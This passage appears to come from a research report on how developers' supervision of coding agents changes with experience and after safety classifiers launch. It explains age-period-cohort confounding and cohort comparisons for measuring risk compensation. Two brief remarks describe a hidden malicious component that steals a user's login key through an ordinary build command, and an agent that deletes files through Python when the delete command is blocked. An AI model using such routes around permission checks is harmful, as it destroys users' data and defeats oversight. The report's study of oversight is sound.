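Experienced users may also check fewer prompts because they have found a better way to supervise. Anthropic interprets the higher interruption rate of experienced Claude Code users this way. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 69.2% of developers said they interrupted or redirected the agent while it worked, while 30.8% reviewed changes step by step. Developers could choose several answers, and the survey doesn't show whether they switched approaches as they gained experience.

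Skill can also make approvals faster without making them less careful. In her first week, Maya might need 10 seconds to work out that a command only lists files. By September, she might recognize it in one second. Her log would show much shorter waits before approval, although she would still stop at a command that deletes something.

Interruption can't replace every check. It works well when an agent spends twenty minutes on the wrong approach, since Maya can stop it halfway. It doesn't help if one command deletes her files before she has read the output. Reading the command beforehand may not help either. Zhong and colleagues describe an ordinary command that builds a program but also runs code hidden in a malicious component. The hidden code reads the user's login key, but the prompt shows only the build command.

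If skill is the main cause, a safeguard that replaces prompts should change new users' supervision more than experienced users'. Experienced users have already shifted much of their supervision to watching and interrupting, while new users would lose the prompts before learning what to watch for. New users' auto-approve rate would jump at launch because the prompts were gone, not because of risk compensation. Their interruption rate would rise only as they gained practice.

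### Saved settings

Users can also reduce their checking once and never revisit the decision. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code had created at least one allow-rule, a saved rule that lets matching shell commands run without a prompt. This share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. 62% of users had either turned on the mode that bypasses permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command.

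Many of these rules covered far more than routine commands. About 5% allowed any shell command, and another 43% allowed any command that starts a programming language such as Python. The second kind is nearly as broad, because a Python program can do almost anything a shell command can. For example, Zhong and colleagues note that an agent unable to use the standard command for deleting files can delete them through Python.

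A saved rule stays the same while a user's attention fades or recovers. If Maya saves one in March because she is in a hurry, it still applies in September, even if she has become more cautious. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect tiredness or deadlines and shouldn't count as a lasting preference. The same caution applies to a rule saved in a hurry.

Saved rules can also lower the approval rate while a user becomes more lenient, because they remove routine prompts that the user would have approved. Suppose Maya's agent proposes 90 routine actions and 10 risky ones. At first she approves all of the routine actions and 7 of the risky ones, so her approval rate is 97%. Later, saved rules cover 80 of the routine actions, so she is prompted for only 20 actions. She still approves the 10 remaining routine actions but now approves 8 of the risky ones, so her approval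 rate falls to 18 out of 20, or 90%.

| Situation | Routine / risky prompts | Approval rate | Risky actions that run |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rules, 70% of risky prompts approved | 90 / 10 | 97% | 7 |
| Rules for 80 routine actions, 80% of risky prompts approved | 10 / 10 | 90% | 8 |
| Rules for 5 risky actions as well, 80% of the other risky prompts approved | 10 / 5 | 93% | 9 |

The approval rate falls and then rises, while the number of risky actions that run increases at every step. An analyst can correct part of the error by weighting Maya's later approval rates by the original mix of prompts. With 90% routine and 10% risky prompts, this gives 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 80 = 98%, which correctly shows that she has become more lenient. But it leaves out the 5 risky actions that rules approve for her in the last row. To include them, the analyst has to count every risky action that runs, with or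 without a prompt.

The same problem affects evidence from medicine. Ancker and colleagues cite a hospital that retired irrelevant drug alerts, after which the share of alerts that pharmacists overrode fell from 93% to 86%. The change in the mix of alerts could explain the whole drop, though pharmacists may also have become more attentive. Suppose pharmacists override 93 of 100 alerts, and the hospital then removes 50 that they always overrode. They would now override 43 of the remaining 50, or 86%, without treating any alert differently.

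A safeguard can also change the effect of rules. Auto mode ignores the broadest ones, such as the rule for any Python command, and sends those actions to its classifier instead. The rules apply again when the user leaves auto mode. For Maya, turning on auto mode could add a check to commands that nobody had been checking, even as fewer prompts made her sessions look less closely supervised.

Some safeguards lead users to choose looser settings. A sandbox, which limits the files a command can reach, sometimes blocks legitimate work, and the agent then asks to run the command outside it. Zhong and colleagues found that repeated requests lead users to turn the sandbox off. These users take less care because the sandbox annoys them. This isn't risk compensation, because they don't feel protected by a sandbox they have turned off.

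### Telling the explanations apart

Breaks, redesigned prompts and visible mistakes can help to show which explanation is at work, because each should affect checking differently.

| Main cause | After a two-week break | After a change only in the prompt's appearance | After the agent makes a visible mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habituation | Users check more, then less again | Users check more for a while | Users may check more briefly |
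| Earned trust | Little change | Little change | Users check more until the agent regains their trust |
| Skill | Little change | Little change | Users watch for that mistake and interrupt sooner |
| Saved settings | The same actions run without prompts | The same actions run without prompts | No change unless users edit their settings |

In the trust example, Maya has stopped reviewing after 200 harmless prompts. If one of the 200 had instead turned out to be harmful, her estimate would be twice as high, 2 in 220, and reviewing would be worthwhile again until prompt 340. Habituation would also allow reviewing to resume, but for a shorter time, since a strong, unexpected event can temporarily restore attention. Knowing how long reviewing lasts therefore helps more to distinguish trust from habituation than knowing whether it resumes.

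These tests are harder to interpret in ordinary usage data. Someone who returns from a two-week holiday may read more carefully because the agent was updated while they were away. A redesigned prompt may make users think the risks have changed. People also don't take breaks at random, and a developer who takes one after a stressful project may have been skipping prompts beforehand because of the deadline. Experiments that assign breaks or new designs at random can remove some of these problems.

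Even a clear result would identify only the main cause among the users studied, and the causes affect one another. For example, a tired user saves a rule that removes routine prompts, then gives the remaining prompts more attention. The tests also don't show whether checking less is a mistake. Maya is right to stop reviewing after 160 harmless prompts if a mistake would really take half an hour of her time, but not if it could destroy work she can't recover.

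## Why can the data alone not separate experience, calendar time and joining date?

Habituation and trust build up as a user gains experience. But supervision can also change with the calendar date, for example when a company releases a better model, and between cohorts, because different kinds of people sign up at different times. Usage data alone can't show how much of the change in Maya's behavior comes from experience, however many users the data cover, because a user's tenure is always the current date minus her joining date. None of the three can change while the other two stay fixed.

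Statisticians call this the age-period-cohort problem. It comes from research on populations, where age is the time since birth and a cohort is everyone born in the same year. Fannon and Nielsen (2018), in *Age-period cohort models*, point out that a cohort can also be the people who entered university in the same year, or the contracts signed in the same year, with age counted from that date. Similarly, users who joined in the same month form a cohort, and their tenure is their age.

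### One set of numbers, three explanations

In an invented example, a company records the share of sessions on auto-approve for each monthly cohort.

| Joined in | January | February | March | April |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 20% | 23% | 26% | 29% |
| February | | 21% | 24% | 27% |
| March | | | 22% | 25% |
| April | | | | 23% |

The share rises by 3 percentage points a month within each cohort. Each cohort is 1 point above the previous one at the same tenure, so January's joiners start at 20%, February's at 21% and March's at 22%. At least three explanations fit every number in the table.

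| Explanation | One more month of experience | One month later in the calendar | Joining one month later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experience | +3 | 0 | +1 |
| Experience and calendar time | +2 | +1 | 0 |
| Calendar time | 0 | +3 | −2 |

We can check the three explanations on users who joined in March, using their April data. These users have one month of experience, the date is three months after January, and they joined two months after January's cohort. Starting from 20%, the experience explanation gives 20 + 3 + 2 = 25%, the mixed explanation gives 20 + 2 + 3 = 25%, and the calendar explanation gives 20 + 9 − 4 = 25%.

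The explanations imply very different things about supervision. If experience is behind the rise, Maya relaxes by 3 points a month because of her own use of the agent, such as answering prompts and saving rules. Newcomers start slightly more permissive each month, perhaps because more of them have already used other agents.

In the mixed explanation, each month of experience adds only 2 points. All users also relax their supervision by another point each calendar month, perhaps because the agent makes fewer mistakes, and users who join later are no different from those who joined earlier.

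If calendar time explains the rise, experience has no effect. All users then relax their supervision by 3 points a month as the agent improves, but each cohort is 2 points more cautious than the last, which could happen if the most enthusiastic users signed up first.

If the trends continue, all three explanations predict that January's joiners will reach 32% in May. The predictions would differ if the company stopped updating the agent and nothing else changed with the calendar. Maya's auto-approval would then keep rising by 3 points a month if experience is the cause, by 2 points on the mixed explanation, and not at all if calendar time is the cause. A refresher course for experienced users might help in the first two cases, but it would have nothing to correct in the third, where experience has no effect.

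### Why the explanations fit equally well

Let *a* be tenure, *p* the calendar date and *c* the joining date, all in months. Let α be the effect of one more month of experience, π the effect of one calendar month, and γ the effect of joining one month later. Leaving out the starting level of 20%, the share of sessions on auto-approve is

*Y* = α*a* + π*p* + γ*c*.

Since *a* = *p* − *c*, the expression *a* − *p* + *c* is always zero. We can multiply it by any number *k* and add it to the equation without changing a single prediction:

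*Y* = (α + *k*)*a* + (π − *k*)*p* + (γ + *k*)*c*.

So we can subtract any amount *k*, positive or negative, from π and add it to both α and γ. If we start from the experience explanation, (α, π, γ) = (3, 0, 1), then *k* = −1 gives the mixed explanation, (2, 1, 0), and *k* = −3 gives the calendar explanation, (0, 3, −2). Setting *k* = −4 gives (−1, 4, −3), in which experience makes users more careful, so the data do not determine even the direction of experience's effect.

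Some combinations of the three effects don't depend on *k*. Replacing *p* with *a* + *c* gives

*Y* = (α + π)*a* + (π + γ)*c*,

and an ordinary regression can estimate both sums. They are identified, which means that the data, together with the stated assumptions, pin them down to one value. Here α + π = 3, the monthly rise within a cohort, and π + γ = 1, the difference between successive cohorts at equal tenure. Subtracting one from the other gives α − γ = 2, the difference between users on the same date whose tenure differs by a month.

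These differences are easy to mistake for the effect of experience. In the same data, auto-approval rises by 3 points per month of tenure when an analyst draws one line for each cohort, but by only 2 points when she draws one line for each calendar month. *Age Period Cohort analysis* (Bell, 2020) gives a more extreme example, in which health appears to improve with age in one graph and worsen in another graph of the same data.

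The problem would remain even with an infinitely large sample, as Fosse and Winship (2019) explain in *Bounding Analyses of Age-Period-Cohort Effects*. Ten times as many users would give more precise estimates of the sums 3 and 1, but would not show how to divide each sum into its parts. Following the same people over time doesn't solve the problem by itself either, because every month adds to both their tenure and the date.

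### Curves, bends and jumps

The ambiguity affects only straight-line trends. Moving an amount *k* from one effect to another shifts every month-to-month change in an effect by the same number of points, so it can't create or remove a change of pace. The data can therefore be used to identify curves, bends and jumps, provided the three effects are additive.

Suppose that auto-approval rises by 5 points in a cohort's first month, 3 in its second and 1 in its third, regardless of the date. Since the slowdown follows tenure and not the calendar, the analyst can attribute it to experience. But how to interpret it still depends on the unknown calendar trend. If calendar time contributes nothing, experience makes users more permissive each month, but by less each time. If calendar time contributes 3 points every month, experience contributes +2, 0 and −2 points, so users first relax, then stay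 the same, then become more careful. Bell warns that a U-shaped pattern can similarly be a real fall and rise or just a slight curve in a steep trend.

Launching a safeguard can produce a jump, which is easier to interpret than a steady rise. Suppose the company switches on a classifier for everyone at the start of May, and every cohort's auto-approval rises by 8 points that month instead of the usual 3. The calendar effect then goes from 0 points in a normal month to 5 in May under the experience explanation, from 1 to 6 under the mixed explanation, and from 3 to 8 under the calendar explanation. The increase is 5 points in each case, so the analyst can measure the jump without knowing which explanation is right.

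Economists have used sudden events in this way. Fannon and Nielsen cite McKenzie's 2006 study of Mexico's peso crisis, which measured the crisis's effect from the sharp break in household consumption. They describe the general question as how much more an outcome changed in one year than in the year before. Researchers can estimate that difference even when they can't identify the underlying trends.

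The 5 points include the effects of everything that changed in May. If the company also released a new model or redesigned the prompts that month, they combine the effects of those changes with the classifier's. The calculation also assumes that auto-approval would otherwise have risen by the usual 3 points.

Risk compensation may also build up slowly. If users come to rely on the classifier over several months, the monthly rise within each cohort might go from 3 to 3.5 points in May and stay there. The analyst can in principle detect this bend, but it would take months to stand out from ordinary variation, and other things will change in the meantime. A safeguard that improves a little every month from the start of the data would be even harder to detect, because its effect would be part of the straight-line trend and produce no bend or jump.

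A model that adds the three effects assumes that the launch affects all cohorts alike, as Fannon and Nielsen note. This may be wrong for a safeguard. In the earlier example of earned trust, the safeguard changed Maya's behavior at her 50th prompt but not at her 5th or 300th. An analyst could estimate a separate jump at launch for each level of experience. But each interaction between the three trends themselves would add another quantity that the data can't determine.

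### Why automatic fixes fail

Statistical software will often estimate all three effects separately after a small change to the model, but every such change adds an assumption about the trends.

The most common workaround is to leave out one of the three variables (tenure, calendar time or joining date), according to *Analyzing Age-Period-Cohort Data* (Fosse and Winship, 2019). The answer then depends on which variable the analyst leaves out. In our example, leaving out calendar time gives the experience explanation, leaving out joining date gives the mixed one, and leaving out tenure gives the calendar one.

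Fosse and Winship recommend at least testing whether the omitted variable produces any curves or jumps, which the data can reveal. A variable that passes this test may still have a straight-line trend. *Moore–Penrose Estimators of Age–Period–Cohort Effects* (Fosse and Winship, 2018) simulates 25,000 observations with true slopes of 0.5 for age, 1.5 for period and 2 for cohort. Because the cohort effect was a straight line, standard measures of fit favored a model without cohorts. But omitting cohorts changes the age slope from 0.5 to 0.5 − 2 = −1.5. In a study of auto-approval, the same error would lead an analyst to conclude that experience makes users more careful when it actually makes them less careful.

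Another fix is to assume that two neighboring groups have the same effect. For instance, an analyst might assume that the calendar effect is the same in January and February. In our example, where all trends are straight lines, this single assumption sets the calendar effect to zero in every month and gives slopes of (3, 0, 1). Assuming instead that the experience effect is the same in users' first and second months gives (0, 3, −2). Fannon and Nielsen use the same slopes to show that switching between these assumptions can reverse the sign of the cohort effect while fitting the data equally well.

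Small errors in such an assumption also add up. If the true calendar effect between January and February was half a point, the estimated effect of experience will be wrong by half a point every month, or 6 points over a year. Bell warns of a similar problem with grouping. Sorting users by the quarter in which they joined, while keeping tenure in months, breaks the exact link between the variables and lets the software produce an answer, but that answer depends on the assumption that people who joined early in a quarter don't differ from those who joined late in it.

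Assuming equal effects can be reasonable when there is a specific reason for it. In a tuberculosis study mentioned by Bell and by Fosse and Winship, Mason and Smith used medical knowledge to treat ages 5–9 and 10–14 as equivalent. An analyst of coding agents could similarly treat two months as equivalent if she knew that the product, the prompts and the news about agents had stayed the same throughout.

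The **intrinsic estimator** replaces such choices with a fixed rule. Out of all the sets of coefficients that fit the data equally well, it picks the one with the smallest sum of squares. Applying this rule directly to the three slopes in our example gives α = 1.67, π = 1.33 and γ = −0.33. These values satisfy α + π = 3 and π + γ = 1, as they must, but nothing we know about developers or agents suggests that they are right.

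The actual estimator applies the rule to a separate coefficient for each tenure group, date and cohort, so its answer also depends on how the analyst sets up those groups. Fosse and Winship showed this with simulated data whose true slopes were 1, 2 and −1, which have the same sums as our example. The analyst must omit one category of each variable from the calculation. The estimator put the cohort slope at 0.05 when they omitted the first categories and at −0.20 when they omitted the last, neither of which is close to the true value of −1.

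They also tested the estimator with more periods of data. They chose slopes of −2, 4 and 1, for which it happens to be correct with three periods, and then added periods without changing the slopes.

| Number of periods | Age slope | Period slope | Cohort slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| True values | −2 | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | −2.00 | 4.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 | −1.21 | 3.21 | 1.79 |
| 100 | −0.58 | 2.58 | 2.43 |
| 1,000 | −0.51 | 2.51 | 2.49 |

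For a company that reruns its analysis every month, the estimated effect of experience could therefore change even if users behaved exactly as before.

Yang, Fu, Land and others defend the estimator on the grounds that it always gives a single answer, which varies less from sample to sample than the answers of other estimators with the same setup. It is also unbiased, in the sense that its average over many samples equals the value it would give for the whole population. The critics accept this but object that the value for the whole population needn't be the true effect. Yang and Land have themselves written that the estimator isn't meant to recover the coefficients that the data leave unidentified.

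Even Yang and Land, who defend the estimator, advise researchers to plot the data first, then check whether one or two of the variables describe the data well enough, and use the estimator only if all three seem to matter. This is sensible for curves and jumps, but the check can't detect a straight-line trend, as the simulation with the missing cohort effect shows.

Hierarchical models, which are also widely used, treat the differences between periods and between cohorts as random variation around an average. Bell reports, as do Fosse and Winship, that these models usually estimate a cohort trend close to zero. In our example, that would give (2, 1, 0), and an analyst might not realize she had assumed that newcomers don't change from one cohort to the next.

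### Bounding the effect of experience

Instead of looking for one answer, an analyst can state what she is willing to assume and work out which answers remain. Fosse and Winship call this bounding. In our example, the two sums mean that once we know α, we also know the other effects:

π = 3 − α and γ = α − 2.

Any limit on one effect therefore limits the other two. An analyst might first assume that neither experience nor calendar time makes users less permissive, so α and π are both at least 0. She might then assume that each cohort is at most half a point more cautious than the one before, and finally that no cohort is more permissive than the one before.

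| Assumptions | Experience (α) | Calendar time (π) | Joining date (γ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Any value | Any value | Any value |
| α and π at least 0 | 0 to 3 | 0 to 3 | −2 to 1 |
| Also γ at least −0.5 | 1.5 to 3 | 0 to 1.5 | −0.5 to 1 |
| Also γ at most 0 | 1.5 to 2 | 1 to 1.5 | −0.5 to 0 |

If all the assumptions hold, three months of experience would account for between 4.5 and 6 points of the 9-point rise in auto-approval within a cohort, which is precise enough for many purposes.

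The range depends on the assumptions, which the analyst has to justify with other evidence. Experience plausibly doesn't make users more careful, since the students in the app store experiment accepted more dangerous apps within three weeks. The assumption about calendar time is weaker. Agents have improved, but fewer developers view AI tools favorably than in earlier years, so users may also have reasons to become more cautious. If π could be as low as −1 and the analyst assumed nothing about cohorts, α could be as high as 4.

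The last row of the table requires neither of these assumptions. It only limits γ to between −0.5 and 0, which puts α between 1.5 and 2 because α is always γ + 2. This range for α depends entirely on how newcomers are changing. If people increasingly arrive with habits from other agents, γ could be positive and α larger than 2.

Later cohorts also start at a later date, so comparing how cohorts behave in their first week gives only π + γ, which the analyst already knows is 1. To separate the two, she would need other information about the people who join, such as a sign-up questionnaire about their jobs and the agents they have used before. Even then, her estimate of γ would depend on her judgment of how much those differences affect auto-approval.

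The shape of the curve can narrow the range further. In the earlier example, the monthly rise slowed from 5 points to 3 to 1, so the effect of experience in the third month is 2 points below its three-month average. If the analyst assumes that experience never makes users more careful during those months, that average must be at least 2 points. This bound is tighter than α ≥ 0 because the assumption applies to every month, not just to the overall trend.

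Fosse and Winship applied the same reasoning to homicide arrests of American men between 1980 and 2012. They assumed that arrest rates rise with age until the early twenties and fall afterwards, which put the age slope between −2.9 and 0. They then assumed that calendar time had not pushed rates steadily down between the early 1980s and the early 1990s, when crack cocaine was spreading. This put the slope between −2.9 and −2.0.

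Bounding can also show that some assumptions can't all be true. In our example, experience having no effect is incompatible with newcomers being just as permissive as before, because α has to be 2 points higher than γ. But if a set of assumptions leaves some possible answers, the data can't show whether the assumptions are true. Real estimates of the two sums would also have margins of error, which would widen every range in the table.

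### Measuring what lies between experience and behavior

Tenure affects behavior only through what happens to users during that time, and an analyst may be able to measure some of that directly. The mechanism-based approach, which Winship and Harding proposed in 2008, builds on this idea. If the analyst can measure every route by which one of the three variables affects behavior, she can estimate the effects of all three.

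Say that experience affects auto-approval only through the number of prompts a user has answered and the number of rules she has saved. The analyst first estimates how both change with tenure, and finds that a month of experience adds 200 prompts and 0.4 rules on average. She then compares users with the same joining date on the same day. They have the same tenure, but some have answered more prompts or saved more rules than others. Among these users, every 100 prompts raise auto-approval by 0.6 points and every rule raises it by 2 points. The effect of a month of experience is

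α = 2 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.2 + 0.8 = 2.

The two sums then give π = 1 and γ = 0, so the mixed explanation is right.

The method works because prompts and rules don't depend only on tenure. If a measure rose by exactly the same amount every month for every user, the data could not separate its effect from the effects of experience and joining date.

If the analyst measures only some of the routes, all three estimates can be wrong. Suppose she has no data on saved rules, so she finds only the 1.2 points per month of tenure that come from prompts. Because tenure is the date minus the joining date, the missing 0.8 points raise her estimate for calendar time by 0.8 and lower her estimate for joining date by 0.8. Her estimates for tenure, calendar time and joining date are then (1.2, 1.8, −0.8). The first two still add up to 3 and the last two to 1, so the fit of her model would not reveal the error,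 and she would attribute to product updates a change that came from users' saved rules.

Bijlsma, Daniel and colleagues (2017), in *An Assessment and Extension of the Mechanism-Based Approach to the Identification*, tested this with simulated deaths from cardiovascular disease. Calendar time affected the risk of death through body weight, smoking, statin drugs and a fourth route representing everything researchers usually can't measure. The estimates were accurate when the model included all four. Leaving out the fourth, which made up about 40% of the calendar effect, biased the estimates for age and cohort as well. The cohort effect, which was only weakly negative in the simulation, appeared strongly negative. Leaving out routes that work in opposite directions caused less bias because the errors partly canceled.

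Developers who like to delegate may give the agent more work, and so see more prompts, and may also choose auto-approve more often. An analyst who compares users by how many prompts they have answered would then overestimate the effect of answering them. In another of Bijlsma and colleagues' simulations, a gene affected people's weight, smoking and risk of death, and leaving it out of the model biased all three estimates. Measuring experience in sessions instead of days has the same problem, because it breaks the exact link with the calendar only by comparing heavy users with light ones.

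A complete list of the factors through which experience with coding agents can lead to auto-approval would include the prompts a user has answered, her saved rules, the mistakes she has noticed, her skill at spotting problems while the agent works, and the kinds of tasks she gives it. Logs can supply the prompts, the rules and some information about the tasks. Measuring trust and skill would require repeated surveys or tests, such as planted commands.

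The analyst could instead measure the specific changes through which calendar time affects supervision. The company knows when it released each model, changed each default setting and redesigned each prompt. These changes happen in steps, so they are easier to separate from a steady trend. A general measure of the agent's quality that rose evenly every month would be much less useful. But a release log leaves out news about accidents, employers' rules and habits that users pick up from other agents.

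Researchers can partly test whether they have found all the routes. If prompts and rules fully explain the effect of experience, tenure should add no further curves or jumps to a model that already includes them. Winship and Harding's model of how alienated Americans feel from politics fit the data well even though it imposed 62 more restrictions than it needed to give an answer. However, a test for curves and jumps would not detect a missing route that adds a straight line.

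An incomplete list of routes can still help to set bounds. Fosse and Winship studied how Americans' vocabulary differs between generations, using years of education as the route. This gave a cohort slope of 0.89. They expected unmeasured routes, such as more television and less newspaper reading, to lower the slope, so they treated 0.89 as the highest plausible value.

In our example, suppose an analyst could measure only prompts, through which experience adds 1.2 points a month. If she assumed that the routes she couldn't measure also make users more permissive, α would be at least 1.2. If she also assumed that newcomers aren't becoming more permissive, α would be between 1.2 and 2, however quickly newcomers were becoming more cautious. The lower bound would be wrong if one of the unmeasured routes made users stricter and outweighed the others, for example if many experienced users had become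 stricter after losing files to an agent.

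## What does comparing users at equal experience, before and after a launch, reveal?

An analyst can measure a safeguard's effect without separating experience from calendar time. In an equal-experience comparison, she compares users who joined before the launch with users who joined after it, once both groups have used the agent for the same length of time. The effect of experience cancels, leaving the safeguard's effect plus drift, which is the change from one cohort to the next at the same level of experience. She can estimate drift from cohorts she observed before the launch.

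### The cohort-by-tenure table

At the invented company from the previous section, auto-approval rises by 3 points a month within each cohort, and each cohort is 1 point above the previous one at the same tenure. On June 1, the company launches a classifier that runs in the background for everyone and doesn't change the prompts or settings. Suppose it raises auto-approval by 4 points for all users from then on. The bold figures are from after the launch.

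| Joined in | 0 months of tenure | 1 month | 2 months | 3 months | 4 months | 5 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 20% | 23% | 26% | 29% | 32% | **39%** |
| February | 21% | 24% | 27% | 30% | **37%** | **40%** |
| March | 22% | 25% | 28% | **35%** | **38%** | **41%** |
| April | 23% | 26% | **33%** | **36%** | **39%** | **42%** |
| May | 24% | **31%** | **34%** | **37%** | **40%** | **43%** |
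| June | **29%** | **32%** | **35%** | **38%** | **41%** | **44%** |
| July | **30%** | **33%** | **36%** | **39%** | **42%** | **45%** |

Each row follows one cohort, and each column shows users with the same tenure. Calendar months run diagonally, so the launch appears as a diagonal line. In June, users who joined in January have five months of tenure, those who joined in March have three, and those who joined in June have zero.

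The equal-experience comparison uses a single column. At three months of tenure, the January cohort was at 29% (in April, before the launch) and the July cohort was at 39% (in October, after it). Only the January and February cohorts reached three months of tenure before the launch, so only they show the drift at that tenure. The March to May cohorts reached it after the launch but spent part of those three months without the classifier. The June cohort was the first to have the classifier throughout.

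Averages over all users can hide how behavior changes with experience. *Averaging Gone Wrong* (2016), a study of Reddit comments from 2007 to 2014, found that the average comment became shorter over time, although within each yearly cohort comments grew steadily longer after an initial drop. An analyst who saw only the average would have concluded that people write less as they gain experience.

### Subtracting the drift

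Let *S* be the safeguard's effect, and let α, π and γ again be the effects of one more month of tenure, calendar time and joining date. After the launch, the share of sessions on auto-approve, leaving out the starting level, is

*Y* = (α + π)*a* + (π + γ)*c* + *S*.

Before the launch, the equation is the same without *S*. Two cohorts at the same tenure have the same *a*, so the first term cancels when we subtract one from the other:

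gap = (π + γ) × months between the cohorts + *S*.

The July cohort joined six months after the January cohort. At 1 point a month, drift accounts for 6 points of the 10-point gap, so the safeguard's effect, *S*, is 4 points (10 = 1 × 6 + *S*). Comparing the cohorts at equal tenure cancels the effect of tenure even if that effect isn't linear, as long as it follows the same curve in both cohorts.

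The drift includes any effect of calendar time because the two cohorts reach three months of tenure on different dates. The analyst doesn't know how much of the drift comes from the calendar and how much from the kind of people who join, but she can still estimate the safeguard effect because all three explanations in the previous section give a drift of 1 point, and so a safeguard effect of 4 points. Fosse and Winship make the general point that a straight-line forecast is the same whichever explanation is right.

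Education researchers have used this design for whole-school reforms, which reach every pupil at once, leaving no untreated pupils in the school. *Estimating Program Impacts on Student Achievement Using “Short” Interrupted Time Series* (Bloom, 1999) describes a school that gives its third-graders the same type of reading test every year. Third grade corresponds to three months of tenure, and each year's class corresponds to a cohort. The researcher draws a line through the average scores of pre-reform classes, extends it, and treats later departures from the line as the reform's effect.

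### Will the drift continue in a straight line?

The estimate of 4 points depends on the drift staying at 1 point a month after February. A small error in the drift rate matters because the analyst multiplies it by six.

| True monthly drift | Drift over six months | Safeguard's effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 3 points | 7 points |
| 1 point | 6 points | 4 points |
| 1.5 points | 9 points | 1 point |
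| 2 points | 12 points | −2 points |

If the drift were 2 points, the same data would mean that the classifier had made users more careful.

A shorter gap reduces this problem. Comparing February's joiners with June's gives 38 − 30 = 8 points over four months, which again leaves 4 for the safeguard. An error of half a point in the monthly drift now changes the answer by 2 points instead of 3. March's joiners are even closer to February's, but they had only just received the classifier when they reached three months. Hausman and Rapson, two economists who studied designs that use a date as a cutoff, warn that estimates can be biased if short-run and long-run effects differ. If users take months to start relying on the classifier, using March's joiners would understate its effect.

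In a later paper, *Measuring the Impacts of Whole-School Reforms*, Bloom compares three ways of projecting the baseline. A curve needs more years of data than most schools have. A straight line is "potentially risky", and Bloom would use one only if the earlier trend is very consistent and he has good reason to expect it to continue. The safest choice is the average of the earlier cohorts, but it suits only data with no clear trend. In our example, the average of January and February is 29.5%, so this method would attribute 9.5 points to the safeguard, more than twice the true effect.

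Adding users doesn't make the projection much more reliable, because the number of cohorts limits its reliability. Suppose cohorts differ randomly from the straight line by about half a point, perhaps because of a conference or an advertising campaign in the month they joined. Bloom's 1999 formula for forecast errors then gives the standard error (the typical size of a chance error) of the estimate based on July's joiners. The figures below assume each cohort has enough users for individual differences to average out.

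| Cohorts observed at three months of tenure before the launch | Standard error |
|---|---|
| 2 (January and February) | 3.9 points |
| 6 (September to February) | 1.0 point |
| 12 (March of the previous year to February) | 0.7 points |

With two cohorts, the likely error is about as large as the effect, even if each cohort contains a million people. The problem is worse at longer tenures. Only January's joiners reached four months' tenure before the launch, so the table contains no information about drift at that tenure. The analyst would have to find older records or use the drift measured at shorter tenures, assuming it is the same for newcomers and more experienced users.

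Projections can go badly wrong even with good data. Baicker and Svoronos (2019), in *Testing the Validity of the Single Interrupted Time Series Design*, tested the method on an Oregon health insurance program that had chosen its participants by lottery. Comparing lottery winners with losers showed that insurance increased emergency department visits. The researchers then ignored the losers and projected the winners' earlier trend forward, as they would have had to do without a lottery. This projection showed a large reduction in visits.

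Projections have done better in other tests. Baicker and Svoronos cite a reanalysis of nine randomized trials in health facilities, in which projections largely agreed with the trial results in eight cases. In the ninth, adding a comparison group fixed the disagreement. They suggest that projections may work better for local changes, such as a new alert in one clinic, than for policies affecting a whole population, because researchers can more easily find out what else happened in a clinic. A classifier that a company switches on for every user at once is more like a population-wide policy.

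The timing of the launch can also bias the projection. A company might launch a classifier because auto-approval among newcomers has just risen unusually fast. If the rise was temporary, extending it would make the projection too high, and the analyst would underestimate risk compensation or miss it entirely.

### Did different people join after the launch?

A gradual change in who joins doesn't bias the comparison, because it is part of the drift, but the analyst can't tell a sudden change around the launch apart from an effect of the safeguard on newcomers.

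The people joining can change quickly. Anthropic reported that Claude Code's user base doubled between January and mid-February 2026, so about half of its users in mid-February had started within the previous six weeks or so, unless many of them were returning. According to Amplifying, a website that compiles figures on Claude Code, Anthropic has said that business subscriptions have quadrupled since the start of 2026. Employers may set rules about what an agent can do, so people who get it through work may start with different settings from those who sign up on their own. Anthropic also found that managers, salespeople and lawyers were the fastest-growing groups of users outside software between October 2025 and April 2026.

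Cohorts from autumn 2025 could therefore have shown a perfectly linear drift and still been a poor basis for predicting how people who joined in February would behave.

The launch can also change who signs up. Cautious developers who had avoided agents might join because of the classifier, which would lower auto-approval among new cohorts and hide risk compensation. Advertising fewer interruptions might attract people who never wanted to check much, which would make risk compensation look larger than it is.

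Even announcing a classifier before its launch can distort the comparison. If some cautious developers hear in February that the classifier is coming and wait until June to join, February's cohort will look more permissive than it otherwise would, so the drift will look too steep. The cohorts after the launch will look stricter because they include the developers who waited. Both errors make the estimated compensation too small.

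Analysts can correct for measurable differences between cohorts by reweighting, which means calculating what the later cohort's average would be if it had the earlier cohort's mix of people. For example, if 80% of January's joiners have personal accounts and 20% have company accounts, while July's joiners are split evenly, analysts would give July's personal-account average a weight of 80% and its company-account average a weight of 20%.

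| At three months of tenure | Personal accounts | Company accounts | Average with the cohort's own mix | Average with January's mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January's joiners | 31% | 21% | 29% | 29% |
| July's joiners | 44% | 34% | 39% | 42% |

With January's mix, the gap is 13 points instead of 10. If the drift with a constant mix is still 1 point a month, the safeguard's effect is 13 − 6 = 7 points, and the arrival of more company users had hidden 3 of them. The analyst must reweight the pre-launch cohorts in the same way, or the drift she subtracts may include a gradual change in the mix that she has already removed from the gap.

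Reweighting can even reverse a result. The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog's *Misadventures in experiments for growth* gives an invented example of a new music store in which fans of electronic dance music account for 80% of page views but only 4% of the wider market. Before reweighting, displaying each song's tempo raises the share of page views that lead to a sale from 4% to 6%. Reweighting the results to match the wider market turns that increase into a drop from 4% to 1.7%. The margin of error for the original layout also roughly doubles, from 0.38 to 0.83 points, because the reweighted figure depends mostly on the few visitors who aren't dance music fans.

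The store can't reweight first-time visitors by taste because it doesn't yet know what they like, so the blog suggests asking them when they sign up. A company with a coding agent could ask new users about their jobs, which agents they have used before, and whether they ran those agents on auto-approve. The last question may be the most valuable, since Bloom found that pupils' earlier test scores predicted later ones far better than all their other recorded characteristics combined.

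The answers have to describe people before they start using the agent. Behavior in the first week is a poor substitute because July's joiners had the classifier from their first day, so it may already have affected what they did. The classifier may also affect which tasks people choose. If users give the agent riskier work because they feel protected, comparing only people who do the same work would remove part of the compensation the analyst wants to measure.

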